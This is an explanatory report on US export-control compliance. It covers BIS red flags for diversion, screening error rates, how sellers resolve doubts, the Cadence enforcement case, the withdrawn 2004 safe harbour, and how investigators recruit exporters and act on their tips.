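| Fit between the product and the buyer or country | 2, 3, 13, 16, 20 | A small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers |
| Conduct during the sale | 1, 5, 6, 7, 12 | The customer declines routine installation |
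| Logistics and destination | 8, 9, 10, 11, 14 | A freight forwarder is the final destination |
| Links to listed parties | 24, 25, 29 | A new customer shares managers with a listed firm |
| The item's own status or history | 19, 22, 23, 26, 28 | Somebody has altered the equipment since its export |

BIS describes its lists as illustrative, so an order that matches none of the 29 flags can still be suspicious. The more often a flag appears in illicit orders relative to honest ones, the more informative it is. A flag is also more useful if the buyer cannot easily avoid raising it.

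**Identity.** A front company exists to buy things, so it often has no staff, premises or earlier customers. A missing business history is a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence because honest start-ups lack one too. Flag 21 is more specific and applies when the final owner or user is uncertain. For example, a distributor with no factory, which therefore cannot be the end user, might order chip-making equipment that the supplier normally customises or installs for the user.

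Flag 15 applies if a customer's website or marketing advertised the ability to develop or make advanced chips before 7 October 2022, when BIS announced its first broad controls on that work. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to remove such claims, so a copy of the website from before that date is better evidence of a company's capabilities than a later one.

An order raises a red flag when the goods don't fit the buyer's stated business or destination. A front company can invent any line of business, but it has to order goods that work for the real user. Pumps for uranium hexafluoride, for example, must resist corrosion, and a coffee plant has no reason to pay for that resistance. For destinations, BIS gives the example of equipment built for 120 volts going to a country that uses 220. The buyer may have lied about the country, but it still had to order a machine that would run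 where it was really going.

The quantity ordered can be just as revealing. Flag 13 concerns parts for spacecraft and certain military equipment. In BIS's example, a customer orders enough parts to service one hundred of a larger item, but the seller knows that the country has two or none. The parts may not need a licence for that country, so only the quantity is suspicious.

For chip equipment, the supplier can check whether the machine suits the factory. Flag 20 applies when a factory that says it makes older kinds of chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones, which it should not need. Flag 16 covers customers who promise not to make advanced chips but order items used mainly or only for making them. The supplier's engineers are well placed to notice either mismatch because they know what each machine does.

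Checking whether an order fits the buyer's stated business is a poor test when the product has both legitimate and prohibited uses. A careful buyer will also choose a cover business that plausibly needs the goods. For example, a front company posing as a maker of corrosion-resistant coatings would raise less suspicion than one posing as a coffee company.

**Conduct.** People who buy an expensive machine for their own use generally want it to work, so they ask technical questions, accept training and let the supplier install it. A purchasing agent buying for someone else may not know what the pump does but still want it (flag 6). A buyer who plans to send the machine elsewhere also has a reason to decline installation, because the supplier's technician would find no machine at the installation address. Willingness to pay cash when the terms call for financing (flag 5) is informative because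 an ordinary business would value the financing.

Honest buyers also do some of these things. A large factory may have its own technicians, and a company developing a new product may refuse to discuss it. Flags based on conduct are also the easiest for a dishonest buyer to avoid. BIS publishes its flags, so the buyer can read them, study the pump's specification sheet and prepare an answer about the end use.

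**Logistics.** Shipping papers sometimes show part of the route that diverted goods take to their real user. A freight forwarder moves goods and has no use for 40 vacuum pumps itself, so if the papers name a forwarder as the final destination, the true destination is missing. An abnormal route is a red flag because it takes extra time and money. Packaging that does not suit the stated shipment or destination suggests that the goods are going somewhere else. Kawasaki and colleagues also warn about cases where a company in a third country pays for or arranges a transaction to which it has no apparent connection.

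Exporters should also watch for red flags in the forwarder's behaviour. Kawasaki and colleagues include cases where a forwarder will not provide a report of the export data it has filed with the government, or routinely uses the exporter's details for filings the exporter did not authorise. A pump maker that never asks for these reports might not find out that someone is shipping goods in its name.

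This group of flags is limited because the seller usually sees only the first leg. A buyer who accepts delivery at an ordinary warehouse and re-exports the pumps a month later raises none of them. The second leg still matters legally. In an example from Kawasaki and colleagues, a US exporter ships to a British distributor and asks it to forward the item to Iran. US law treats this as an export to Iran, and both companies may be liable.

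**Links to listed parties.** When BIS lists a company, its managers can register a new one within weeks. Two of the December 2024 flags are therefore based on personnel and product requirements, which are harder to replace than a name. Flag 24 applies when a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders, such as the process engineers who run its production, overlap with those of a listed company. Suspicion is stronger if the supplier used to sell the same or nearly the same item to the listed company. Flag 25 applies when a new customer asks for an item or service that the supplier designed or modified for a customer that is now listed.

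In the second case, the order itself identifies the buyer. Suppose a supplier once built a pump with an unusual flange for one factory, and BIS later listed the factory's owner. If an unfamiliar customer then orders the same flange, that customer has probably taken over the owner's work. A government analyst searching company registers would not see this, but the supplier could find it by comparing new orders with its own sales records.

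**The item's status and history.** Complex equipment needs upkeep, so a buyer who has diverted a machine may have to return to its maker. Flag 23 applies when someone asks a supplier to service, install or upgrade an item that a third party has altered since its export, for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. New components found by a technician inside the machine are direct evidence of what it now does. Under flag 22, a supplier that is unsure whether the item ever had the licence it needed must also stop and ask. Continuing the repair could breach the ban on dealing in an item after a known violation.

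Flag 19 has a numerical threshold, but applying it may require an estimate. It covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, when the customer is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country and the product contains both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI systems. BIS lets the foundry estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the chip. At a hypothetical but realistic density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 400 square millimetres could hold at most 40 billion. A result below the threshold is therefore enough to show that the chip is below it. The true count may be much lower than the estimate, so if the result is above the threshold, the foundry can count the transistors from the design file. When it knows that several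 small chips will share a package, it has to add up the transistors in the ones it makes.

Flag 27 applies when a physical link, such as a bridge or tunnel, joins the customer's building to one where advanced chips are made. BIS is concerned that production can move between the buildings, so it treats them as a single facility unless it has issued an opinion that clears the connection. A supplier that checks only the postal address on the order would miss the link.

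### Name matching and behavioural flags

Screening software usually looks for approximate matches, because a company's name can be mistyped or have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. A typical program strips out punctuation and endings such as "Ltd", measures how similar the remaining text is to each name on the list, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misspellings but also flags more innocent companies with similar names. Addresses and other identifying details help the reviewer tell whether an alert is a true match.

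Name matching works well against a listed company that orders under its own name or a close variant. It is fast enough to apply to every order, and a confirmed match is strong evidence because a government has already investigated the party and reached a conclusion. But it can only find parties that a government has already identified. If the trading company behind the pump order was registered last month, no list contains its name, and even perfect software would clear it.

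Behavioural flags can catch the new company because they don't depend on prior knowledge of it. It may still order pumps that a coffee plant would never need, decline installation or employ an engineer whom the sales manager remembers from a listed firm. These checks take more skill because someone who understands vacuum pumps has to decide whether the specification suits freeze-drying, whereas software can compare a delivery address with a list of freight forwarders. Behavioural flags may also miss a listed company that orders a suitable product openly and behaves like any other customer.

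False alarms from name matching mostly involve firms that share a name with a listed party, and a second identifier often clears them. Behavioural flags more often raise false alarms about new businesses, small distributors and secretive inventors, who take longer to clear.

### Why most flags are false

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when illicit orders are rare. In an example with invented figures, a manufacturer receives 50,000 orders a year, of which 10 are illicit. Its screening catches 80 per cent of the illicit orders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones.

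The screen therefore flags 8 of the 10 illicit orders and 2 per cent of the 49,990 honest ones, or about 1,000. Only about 0.8 per cent of the roughly 1,008 flagged orders are illicit. If each review takes two hours, reviewing them all takes about 2,016 hours, or about one full-time job.

In general, if *b* is the share of all orders that are illicit, *d* the share of illicit orders that the screen catches and *f* the share of honest orders that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged orders that are illicit is

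*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Illicit orders flagged | Honest orders flagged | Illicit share of flags | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 2,016 |
| False-flag rate halved to 1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 1,016 |
| Every illicit order caught | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 2,020 |
| 100 illicit orders instead of 10 | 80 | 998 | 7.4% | 2,156 |

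Halving the false-flag rate nearly doubles the share of flags that are genuine and saves half a job's worth of work, without missing any more illicit orders. Catching every illicit order finds two more buyers, which may matter a great deal if they are building centrifuges, but it hardly changes what the reviewer sees each day. In practice the false-flag and detection rates tend to move together, so if the manufacturer halves its false flags by raising the alert threshold, it will probably miss some illicit orders that it used to catch.

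About 0.8 per cent of flagged orders (1 in 126) are illicit, some forty times the rate among all orders (1 in 5,000), so the screen is still useful. But the work is discouraging, because a reviewer who checks four flagged orders a day will see an illicit one only about every six weeks, and may not recognise it.

A second, independent test would help much more than a small improvement to the first. Suppose the manufacturer applies another test with the same error rates to the 1,008 flagged orders. It would flag about 6 of the 8 illicit orders and 20 of the 1,000 honest ones, so roughly a quarter of the orders flagged twice would be illicit. Real red flags are seldom this independent. An honest distributor may have no business history, an unfamiliar end user and a forwarder's address simply because it is new.

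The BIS guidance does not allow the manufacturer to ignore orders with only one red flag, since a single flag is enough to create the duty to inquire. Ignoring them would save nearly all the review time but let about two more illicit orders through. Counting flags is a reasonable way to decide which orders to review first.

A company can estimate its false-flag rate by counting the flags that its reviewers clear. The catch rate is much harder to measure, because a missed order looks like any other sale unless an investigator later traces the goods. To test name matching, the company can enter altered versions of listed names and count how many the software finds. To test behavioural screening, it has to invent whole orders, and the result depends on how well the tester imitates a real front company.

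A software vendor's accuracy figure cannot replace these two rates. In the invented example, the screen classifies 98 per cent of orders correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.98 per cent correctly and miss all ten illicit buyers.

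## Resolving a red flag and deciding what to do

Suppose the pump maker's screen stops the order for 40 pumps because a freight forwarder will take delivery and the coffee company has never bought vacuum equipment before. BIS expects the seller to ask whether there is an innocent explanation, without avoiding unfavorable information, and to pass the facts to a responsible senior person. The seller should then reassess the whole order before shipping it, refusing it or submitting the facts to BIS.

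### From the first question to a decision

An explanation has to fit the flag that prompted it. In a 2004 draft of its guidance, which it later withdrew, BIS gave the example of a customer who suddenly changes the delivery instructions. The seller could resolve that flag by establishing that a fire had recently damaged the original site. The same fire wouldn't resolve a different flag, such as a coffee plant ordering pumps that can handle uranium hexafluoride.

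BIS also wrote in the draft that the depth of the inquiry should depend on the seller's position. A manufacturer negotiating a special order in an industry it knows well should investigate more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf parts.

The salesperson who won the order is a poor judge of it, particularly if a commission depends on the sale. The senior reviewer needs to see the sales e-mails, the credit check and any service records together, because each department may hold a fact that looks harmless by itself.

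BIS warns that a policy of avoiding "bad" information does not protect a company from liability and would usually count as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. Keeping such facts from senior staff can therefore increase the penalty, and it also helps to prove knowledge.

### What evidence settles a doubt

The most useful evidence is what an honest buyer can easily provide and a front company cannot. Technical questions often produce it. An engineer at a real coffee plant knows how much water vapour the pumps must remove, what power supply the building has and where the pumps will stand. A purchasing agent may have to invent the answers. The same approach works for other products. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists among BIS's newer red flags a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run the advanced chips it has ordered.

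The pump maker can also call the coffee company, using a number it has found itself rather than the one on the order. If the coffee company has never heard of the trading company, the inquiry is over. The call reveals less if the coffee company is part of the scheme, since whoever answers will confirm the order.

A site visit shows whether the plant exists and has room and power for 40 pumps. It is expensive for a small order, and it cannot rule out that the pumps will be moved elsewhere a month later. The seller also can't count on the government to make the visit. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, but only 54 took place before shipment.

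For an existing customer, the best evidence may already be in the seller's files. Its technicians' installation and repair records show where earlier machines went. The e-mail addresses that the customer's engineers use for support requests may show whom they work for.

An end-use statement signed by a suspect buyer is weak evidence of the real end use, because a buyer who has lied on an order form will repeat the lie in the statement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, recommends always asking for a statement, because the stated use may itself raise a red flag and the document is evidence of the seller's diligence. The statement also commits the buyer to an account that the seller can check, and once a red flag has appeared, the seller needs to verify that account.

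### What inquiry does to the numbers

The manufacturer in the earlier example had about 1,008 flagged orders, of which 8 were illicit. Suppose its inquiries clear 98 per cent of the honest orders and keep 90 per cent of the illicit ones. About 20 honest orders and 7 illicit ones then reach the senior reviewer, so roughly a quarter of the reviewer's cases are illicit. The manufacturer still ships about three of the year's ten illicit orders, because the screen missed two and the inquiries cleared about one.

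The result depends heavily on the quality of the inquiry. The last row of the table shows the result if the manufacturer clears every customer who signs an end-use statement, and if 99 per cent of honest buyers and 95 per cent of illicit ones sign.

| Inquiry | Honest orders left | Illicit orders left | Illicit share | Illicit orders cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 20 | 7.2 | 26% | 0.8 |
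| Clears only 90% of honest orders | 100 | 7.2 | 7% | 0.8 |
| Retains only half of illicit orders | 20 | 4 | 17% | 4 |
| Accepts any signed statement | 10 | 0.4 | 4% | 7.6 |

The signed statement clears nearly every illicit buyer that the screen had caught. A manager who looked only at the workload would still prefer it, because it leaves ten cases to decide instead of 27.

### Refuse, report, apply or wait

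The manufacturer can now refuse all 27 orders and tell nobody. It would lose 20 honest sales, or one in 2,500, and avoid any liability for shipping the other seven. A self-interested seller has little reason to do more.

Refused buyers can try other manufacturers. The manufacturer stops 72 per cent of illicit orders, since its screen flags 80 per cent of them and it refuses 90 per cent of those after inquiry. If every other pump maker does equally well and none shares what it learns, a buyer has a 48 per cent chance of getting the pumps by approaching two makers, 63 per cent with three and 81 per cent with five. These figures assume that each maker's decision is independent. A crude cover story might fail everywhere, but a buyer who learns from each refusal which answer gave it away will do better at the next attempt.

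A seller who refuses and reports gives the authorities a chance to interrupt that search, but has to spend time writing up the enquiry and gets little in return. BIS offers a confidential form, but its online *Know your customer guidance* notes that the form generates no e-mail to the sender. The text of the final step on that page offers refusal and disclosure as alternatives, although the heading, "Refrain from the transaction, disclose the information to BIS and wait", seems to require disclosure even from a seller who refuses.

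In a withdrawn 2004 draft, BIS encouraged sellers who refused an order to report any information about completed or attempted violations. The current guidance has no such sentence, although Kawasaki and colleagues list notifying Export Enforcement as one of the steps when a seller cannot resolve a red flag.

The seller can instead apply for a licence, which makes sense when it still wants the sale and thinks the customer may be honest. The government gets the full file and makes the decision. The main drawback is delay. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, and an honest coffee company may not wait two months for its pumps. Few firms seem to have applied for this reason in the past. When BIS searched its records for 2003, it found only 149 businesses that had applied for licences because of what they knew about an end use or end user.

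Sometimes investigators want a seller to keep an order open. According to Shipping Solutions, an export-software company, BIS uses a "Project Guardian" letter to ask a company to deny an order from a particular foreign party, or at least delay it until a BIS field office has advised on how to proceed. The seller gives up control of the timing and may have to put off a customer without explaining why. A seller should not keep an order open for investigators on its own initiative, because General Prohibition Ten and § 764.2(e) apply even if its motives are good.

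### Cadence and the customer that did not exist

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip-design tools, had most of the evidence described above and kept selling. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, its Chinese subsidiary made 56 sales and loans worth $45.3 million to Central South CAD Center (CSCC) between 2015 and 2020. CSCC was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in its TianHe supercomputers, which BIS believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. BIS did not list the alias until June 2022, so searching the Entity List for CSCC at the time of the sales would have found nothing.

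The sales staff knew of a connection between CSCC and the university that the list did not show. In 2014 and again in 2016, they requested training invitations for people from CSCC, and the letters named the university. In May 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), the subsidiary's head of sales e-mailed colleagues that the subject was "too sensitive" and told them to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters.

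The customer's registered address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus, where Cadence installed hardware. Technicians saw the site, and one described it as a "military based campus".

Finance staff also came across the problem, through credit reviews. BIS found that Cadence had reviewed the customer's credit since 2011 without obtaining financial information about it. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese, and that two commercial credit databases did not list the company. A vice president in finance suggested relying on the customer's payment history instead. That history may have shown whether the customer would pay, but it did not establish who the customer was. The subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of products.

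In August 2016, the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told a colleague that CSCC made chips for TianHe, the supercomputer for which the university had been added to the Entity List.

Cadence had a procedure for escalating such facts. Its export control officer, the only one it employed until 2019, had e-mailed staff about the university on the day of the listing and had trained them to report customers with military links. But some employees hid the connection. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly e-mail and resend it without a reference to the People's Liberation Army. Commission may explain some of this. The Department of Justice calculated that almost half of one salesperson's 2020 pay potentially came from commission on sales to CSCC. For three more senior employees the share was below 1.5 per cent, so commission is a weaker explanation for their actions.

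In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that its purchases involved no prohibited use or user. Sales continued for another 20 months. In mid-2020, after BIS changed its military end-use rules, Cadence's compliance staff began reviewing Chinese customers. They could find no public record of CSCC, but in Cadence's own files they found contacts with university e-mail addresses and hardware installed on the campus. As a result of the review, Cadence cut off CSCC on 10 September 2020.

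Cadence then repeated the mistake by agreeing to let CSCC assign its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close links to the university. Before agreeing, it confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, checked its addresses and obtained a signed certificate that nobody connected with a listed party would use the products. Employees meanwhile described CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer", and a salesperson gave the same university professor as the contact for both. The checks confirmed that Phytium existed, which was not in doubt, but did not address its link to the university or the history of the products. Cadence by then had reason to know that it had exported the products illegally, so transferring them breached General Prohibition Ten.

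The case also shows that one supplier's refusal may achieve little. In October 2020 the head of CSCC complained to a Cadence executive about the suspension and listed other American companies that were still doing business with CSCC. BIS subpoenaed Cadence's records in February 2021, but CSCC was not added to the Entity List as an alias until more than 21 months after Cadence stopped selling to it.

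In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay criminal penalties of $117.8 million, a $72.5 million fine plus forfeiture of the $45.3 million. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Because each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, the total was $140.6 million, about three times the value of the exports. In *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty*, the Department of Justice cited the company's failure to disclose the misconduct voluntarily and gave it only partial credit for cooperating. BIS (2026) announced a larger penalty for Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The company agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for shipments worth $126 million.

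### The safe harbour that BIS withdrew

A seller who clears a red flag in good faith still risks BIS later finding the explanation inadequate. The safe harbour BIS proposed in October 2004 would have removed much of that risk. To qualify, a seller would have had to meet the ordinary licence requirements, check the parties against government lists, resolve every red flag and, before shipping, send BIS a written report of the flags it found and how it resolved them.

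BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree, disagree and specify what information it still needed, issue an "is informed" notice, or ask for more time. If BIS did not reply by the due date, the seller could not treat silence as approval. The seller had to telephone BIS and was protected only if BIS said it would not be replying. A seller who actually believed that a forbidden use was more likely than not, or who withheld relevant facts, was not protected.

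BIS withdrew the proposal on 18 October 2006, after receiving 18 comments. Several commenters predicted that few firms, if any, would use such a long and complex scheme. Some pointed out that a licence application would be simpler and probably faster. BIS concluded that the proposal would neither clarify exporters' responsibilities nor make the rules more effective.

The commenters had a good point about delay. Under the existing guidance, a seller who has resolved its doubts can ship the same day. Under the safe harbour, that seller had to wait about six weeks to get protection against a risk it might consider small.

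Exporters still need some protection. During the dispute over the Affiliates Rule, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies trading with China, proposed a new safe harbour that would let firms rely on the result of "commercially reasonable due diligence" for 365 days (USCBC, 2025). It argued that companies otherwise pause or end harmless business, including medical sales, when they cannot establish who owns a customer. The council's members would benefit from the change, but the harm it describes is plausible, because a seller that fears being judged in hindsight will refuse some honest buyers with incomplete paperwork.

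The opposite danger is that firms will carry out the required steps without trying to learn anything. Cadence's checks on Phytium would have looked adequate on paper. The 2004 draft guarded against this by excluding sellers with actual knowledge from its safe harbour, and under its guidance an employee's knowledge could count as the company's. A compliance officer could have filed an honest report and still lost the protection because a colleague in sales knew something the officer did not. This risk would have made the safe harbour less reassuring to large companies, but it would also have given them a reason to search their own records before filing.

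Reports under the 2004 scheme would have shown BIS the orders that sellers investigate and then clear, which it rarely sees. In the invented example there are about 981 of these, and one is probably illicit. An analyst who recognised the buyer's name could catch the seller's mistake before the pumps shipped. But BIS would have to read 981 reports from a single manufacturer to find that order, and 31 such manufacturers would send it about as many reports as the 30,500 licence applications it processed in 2025. A safe harbour limited to a few sensitive products would be easier to run. One that required diligence from the seller but no report would spare BIS the reading, though BIS would learn nothing new about these buyers.

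## How governments recruit sellers and act on their tips

US law rarely compels sellers to report orders they have refused, so investigators have to ask for this information. They need the help because there were roughly 170,000 exports of dual-use items in 2021 for each BIS enforcement agent and analyst. A BIS official said in a speech that there were more than 32 million such exports that year, and that BIS had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to find the illegal ones.

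### Visits, seminars and tip forms

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has sent agents to manufacturers and exporters under a programme called Project Shield America. The Customs Service started it in 2001, according to a speech by Morton (2010), then director of ICE. Agents choose companies whose products they believe weapons programmes or terrorist organisations want to buy, according to an older ICE page. They discuss export law, licensing and red flags with the companies' staff. ICE's *Project Shield America* encourages companies to report all suspicious export enquiries but does not say that they must. Morton recommended that exporters make such reporting a strict company policy.

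HSI agents also build relationships with freight handlers, who see things the sales team does not. Some of ICE's red flags, such as a label stuck over an older one or a package too heavy for the product on the invoice, are meant for people who physically handle the package.

BIS agents make similar visits. The FBI investigates illegal exports too, and a seller can take a suspicion to its nearest field office.

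Seminars reach more companies for less money. For *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls*, Dorawa and Wallace (2023) interviewed six specialists who had worked for US training programmes, mostly with foreign governments and companies. The specialists recommended attracting as large an audience as possible. Attendance is voluntary, but some countries reward it with faster access to licensing officials. Large companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric often come to explain that they will only do business with firms that comply with export controls.

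Large audiences are better for teaching than for collecting tips, because a sales manager is unlikely to describe a doubtful customer in a room full of competitors. In a private meeting, an agent can learn of suspicions that nobody at the company thought worth reporting. In February 2009, for example, HSI and Commerce Department agents visiting Pfeiffer Vacuum in New Hampshire learned of a suspicious order from a new Canadian customer, and a joint investigation with the Canadian authorities followed. BIS has also tried smaller gatherings. According to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*, its enforcement office held eight meetings that year at which business executives and law enforcement staff discussed cooperation.

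A seller who has not met an agent can submit tips through a hotline or an online form. BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to add questions to its form, partly to help staff sort tips more effectively. BIS also has authority to pay informers, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), though a seller could hardly count on a reward.

### Letters about particular buyers

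BIS sometimes knows of a suspicious buyer before the seller does. Its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) describes four ways the agency passes on such information. Of these, only an "is informed" notice itself imposes a licence requirement.

| Tool | What the authorities provide | What they ask of the company | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
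| Visit or seminar | Advice on the law and red flags | Attend, and report suspicious enquiries | No |
| Hotline or tip form | A confidential way to report | Describe the suspected violation | No |
| Supplier-list letter | Names of foreign parties that may be diverting goods | Look for red flags in any dealings with them | No, but the company must resolve any red flag before shipping |
| Project Guardian request | A party or product to watch for | Refuse or suspend the order and contact a field office | No, but the company must resolve the red flag before shipping |
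| Red-flag letter | A warning that an existing customer may have diverted similar goods | Investigate before filling another order | No, but the company must resolve the red flag before shipping |
| "Is informed" notice | A new licence requirement | Apply for a licence before going ahead | Yes |

BIS began sending one set of supplier lists in March 2024. They named foreign companies that, according to commercial trade data, had been diverting goods to Russia. The goods fell into 50 customs categories that Russia wants for its weapons programmes. A company could receive a list even if it had never dealt with anyone on it.

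A letter helps only the company that receives it, so BIS also encourages exporters of these goods to check their customers against a public website. The Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative, runs the site, which shows which companies have shipped the goods to Russia since 2023.

A Project Guardian request can concern a product as well as a buyer. BIS could ask several pump makers to look out for enquiries about one corrosion-resistant model, even if it did not know which front company would send them. Of the four tools, a Project Guardian request is the most likely to produce a tip, because BIS asks the company to contact a field office when such an enquiry arrives.

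*US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, treats every BIS letter except the "is informed" notice as a request for voluntary action. The letters themselves do only request action, but a company that receives one has less freedom than "voluntary" suggests. BIS regards a Project Guardian request or a red-flag letter as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur, which is close to the legal definition of knowledge. A pump maker that ignores such a letter and ships loses most of its defence, and BIS will treat its conduct as an aggravating factor.

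Such a warning is also harder to clear than an ordinary red flag. If BIS has identified a party as a likely source of illegal re-exports, the seller should find positive evidence that the party has stopped and keep detailed records of how it checked.

If the pump maker provides information in response to a Project Guardian request, BIS will count that in its favour in any later enforcement case, even one about unrelated conduct. This is one of the few concrete benefits a seller gets for reporting.

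### From a tip to a case

If the pump maker suspects the coffee company, calling BIS before answering the order leaves investigators more options, since a buyer who receives a refusal may disappear. The pump maker can suspend the order in the meantime, but it should not negotiate further on its own initiative.

The investigators start with the record of the enquiry. The pump maker should keep the original e-mails, drawings, telephone numbers, delivery address and proposed payment method, and notes of anything the buyer said by telephone. A summary is less useful because the salesperson may leave out an important detail that seemed trivial. For example, an address that means nothing to the company could match one in another investigation.

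Someone then has to find out whether the coffee company really wants the pumps. The seller can call the company as part of its ordinary checks, but once it has reported the buyer, it should ask the investigators first, because the call will warn the company if it is part of the scheme. BIS can instead send one of its officers stationed at US embassies and consulates. BIS says these officers carried out about 88 per cent of its end-use checks in fiscal year 2025. The seller supplies the names and contact details it has.

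Investigators can then check government records for information that no single seller has. Licence applications may show that the trading company named a different end user for an earlier purchase, and export filings may show where its other goods went. An HSI command centre asks the licensing agencies to rule on whether particular goods needed a licence. Since 2007 HSI has also run a network that, as Morton explained, coordinates agencies' investigations partly so that they do not interfere with each other. Otherwise BIS might arrest a buyer with whom an undercover HSI agent was about to do business. The pump maker helps by providing records of any earlier sales to the parties, including serial numbers.

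After these checks, the investigators may ask the pump maker to refuse the order. This keeps its pumps away from the buyer, but the investigators lose the chance to learn where they were going. If the goods have already left the factory, customs officers may be able to stop them at the port, using the seller's shipping papers to identify the right container.

In a monitored delivery, investigators let a package travel under surveillance to find out who collects it. They may first replace the contents with something harmless. The seller packs and ships as usual, tells the investigators about every change the buyer makes, and otherwise follows their instructions. The investigators could lose track of the package, so sending real goods is a poor choice if the buyer needs only one item.

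An undercover sale gives investigators more control because the seller introduces an agent as a colleague or another supplier, and the agent takes over the correspondence. In December 2006, a buyer approached a British representative of the US company ViaSat. The representative only received the first enquiry, and undercover HSI agents handled the rest. They did not arrest the buyer until June 2009.

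Many reports have much less dramatic results. BIS may decide no action is warranted or send a warning letter. In a more serious case, it may propose charges and try to settle, bring formal charges if the settlement fails, or refer the matter to the Department of Justice for prosecution. The seller may have to supply records or a witness if the case reaches court. US authorities can impose penalties only if they can prove a violation against somebody they can reach. If the coffee company is abroad and the pump maker never shipped, the most useful outcome may be a Project Guardian request to the other pump makers.

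### What the published counts measure

Agencies publish more figures about their outreach than about the tips it brings in.

| Published count | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 7,033 visits by BIS enforcement agents | 2015 to 2019 | Outreach |
| More than 147 BIS outreach activities | 2020 | Outreach |
| 35,516 telephone and e-mail enquiries to BIS | Fiscal year 2025 | Requests for help from exporters |
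| 660 expected reports of violations | Yearly estimate from 2026 | Tips and self-disclosures together |
| 705 detentions and 232 seizures by BIS | Fiscal year 2025 | Intervention |
| 1,313 HSI investigations of possible illegal exports | Fiscal year 2009 | Investigative work |
| 190 HSI convictions | Fiscal year 2009 | Results, however the case began |
| 65 convictions from BIS investigations | Fiscal year 2025 | Results, however the case began |

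The visit count comes from a presentation by BIS's Boston field office and averages about 1,500 a year. The Boston office made 800 of the visits, more than a tenth of the total, although BIS had agents in 22 places around the country. A company's chance of a visit therefore probably depended a good deal on its location.

The 2020 figure, which Dorawa and Wallace take from BIS, is only about a tenth of the earlier yearly number of visits, even though it covers conferences, trade shows and individual visits. The pandemic must have reduced travel, but BIS probably also counted differently, so the two figures do not show a trend.

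Outreach targets have the same weakness. Estevez, Kurland and Borman's *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology* set BIS a goal of reaching at least 2,500 companies, governments and other parties by September 2025, which BIS could meet without receiving any tips. It also set separate goals for more enforcement outcomes and end-use checks, which measure results more directly.

The estimate of 660 reports is the closest thing to a count of tips, but BIS made it to calculate the paperwork burden on the public, at 2 hours and 50 minutes per report. It also includes companies that disclose their own violations. Even so, reporting appears to be uncommon. The manufacturer in the earlier invented example still had 27 suspicious orders after its inquiries. If 25 such manufacturers each reported 27 orders, the total would exceed BIS's estimate for the whole country.

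Counts of convictions and penalties are better measures of results, but they do not show what sellers contributed. BIS's convictions for 2025 include drug and firearms cases, where a pump maker's red flags would not have helped. Penalty totals are even harder to interpret, because almost 90 per cent of the $108 million in administrative penalties BIS imposed that year came from the Cadence case.

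### Why companies hear nothing back

A company that reports a buyer may never learn what happened. In a version of its *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* archived in 2013, BIS said that it does not reply by e-mail, in order to protect the sender, but that in most cases an agent would telephone. The agent can use the call to ask questions, but it may come long before there is any result to report.

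Investigators have good reasons to keep quiet while a case is open. A salesperson who wants the commission might warn the buyer, and staff may conceal what they know from their own compliance department, as happened in the Cadence case. An undercover operation can last for years, as the ViaSat enquiry did. Morton said that much of HSI's work in this area could not be discussed publicly.

These reasons are weaker once the case is over. If prosecutors have published an indictment, an agent can send it to the company that supplied the first e-mail. If investigators have dropped the case, the company might take the news as clearance to sell, but the investigators could say they have reached no conclusion about the buyer.

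Screening also gets worse when governments don't tell sellers what came of their tips. A pump maker, for example, seldom learns whether it cleared the right orders, so it may keep refusing an honest distributor or stop reporting a type of enquiry that investigators find valuable.

A company that hears nothing back about a tip cannot tell whether the agency is keeping its work secret or neglecting the tip, and some tips probably do receive little attention. According to BIS's budget submission, its field agents were handling an average of 23 cases each in 2025, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and HSI agents doing similar work. BIS told Congress that this workload kept its agents from addressing many potential violations. In July 2026, the head of BIS told a House committee that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

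Both statements come from an agency asking for money, which gives it a strong incentive to stress its shortages. But the difference in caseloads is large, and so are BIS's requests. Kessler wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its overseas staff from 25 to 65. BIS's enforcement chief had said in February that new resources would bring more leads and more outreach to business (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). More leads would mean a longer queue unless enough of the new staff are investigators.

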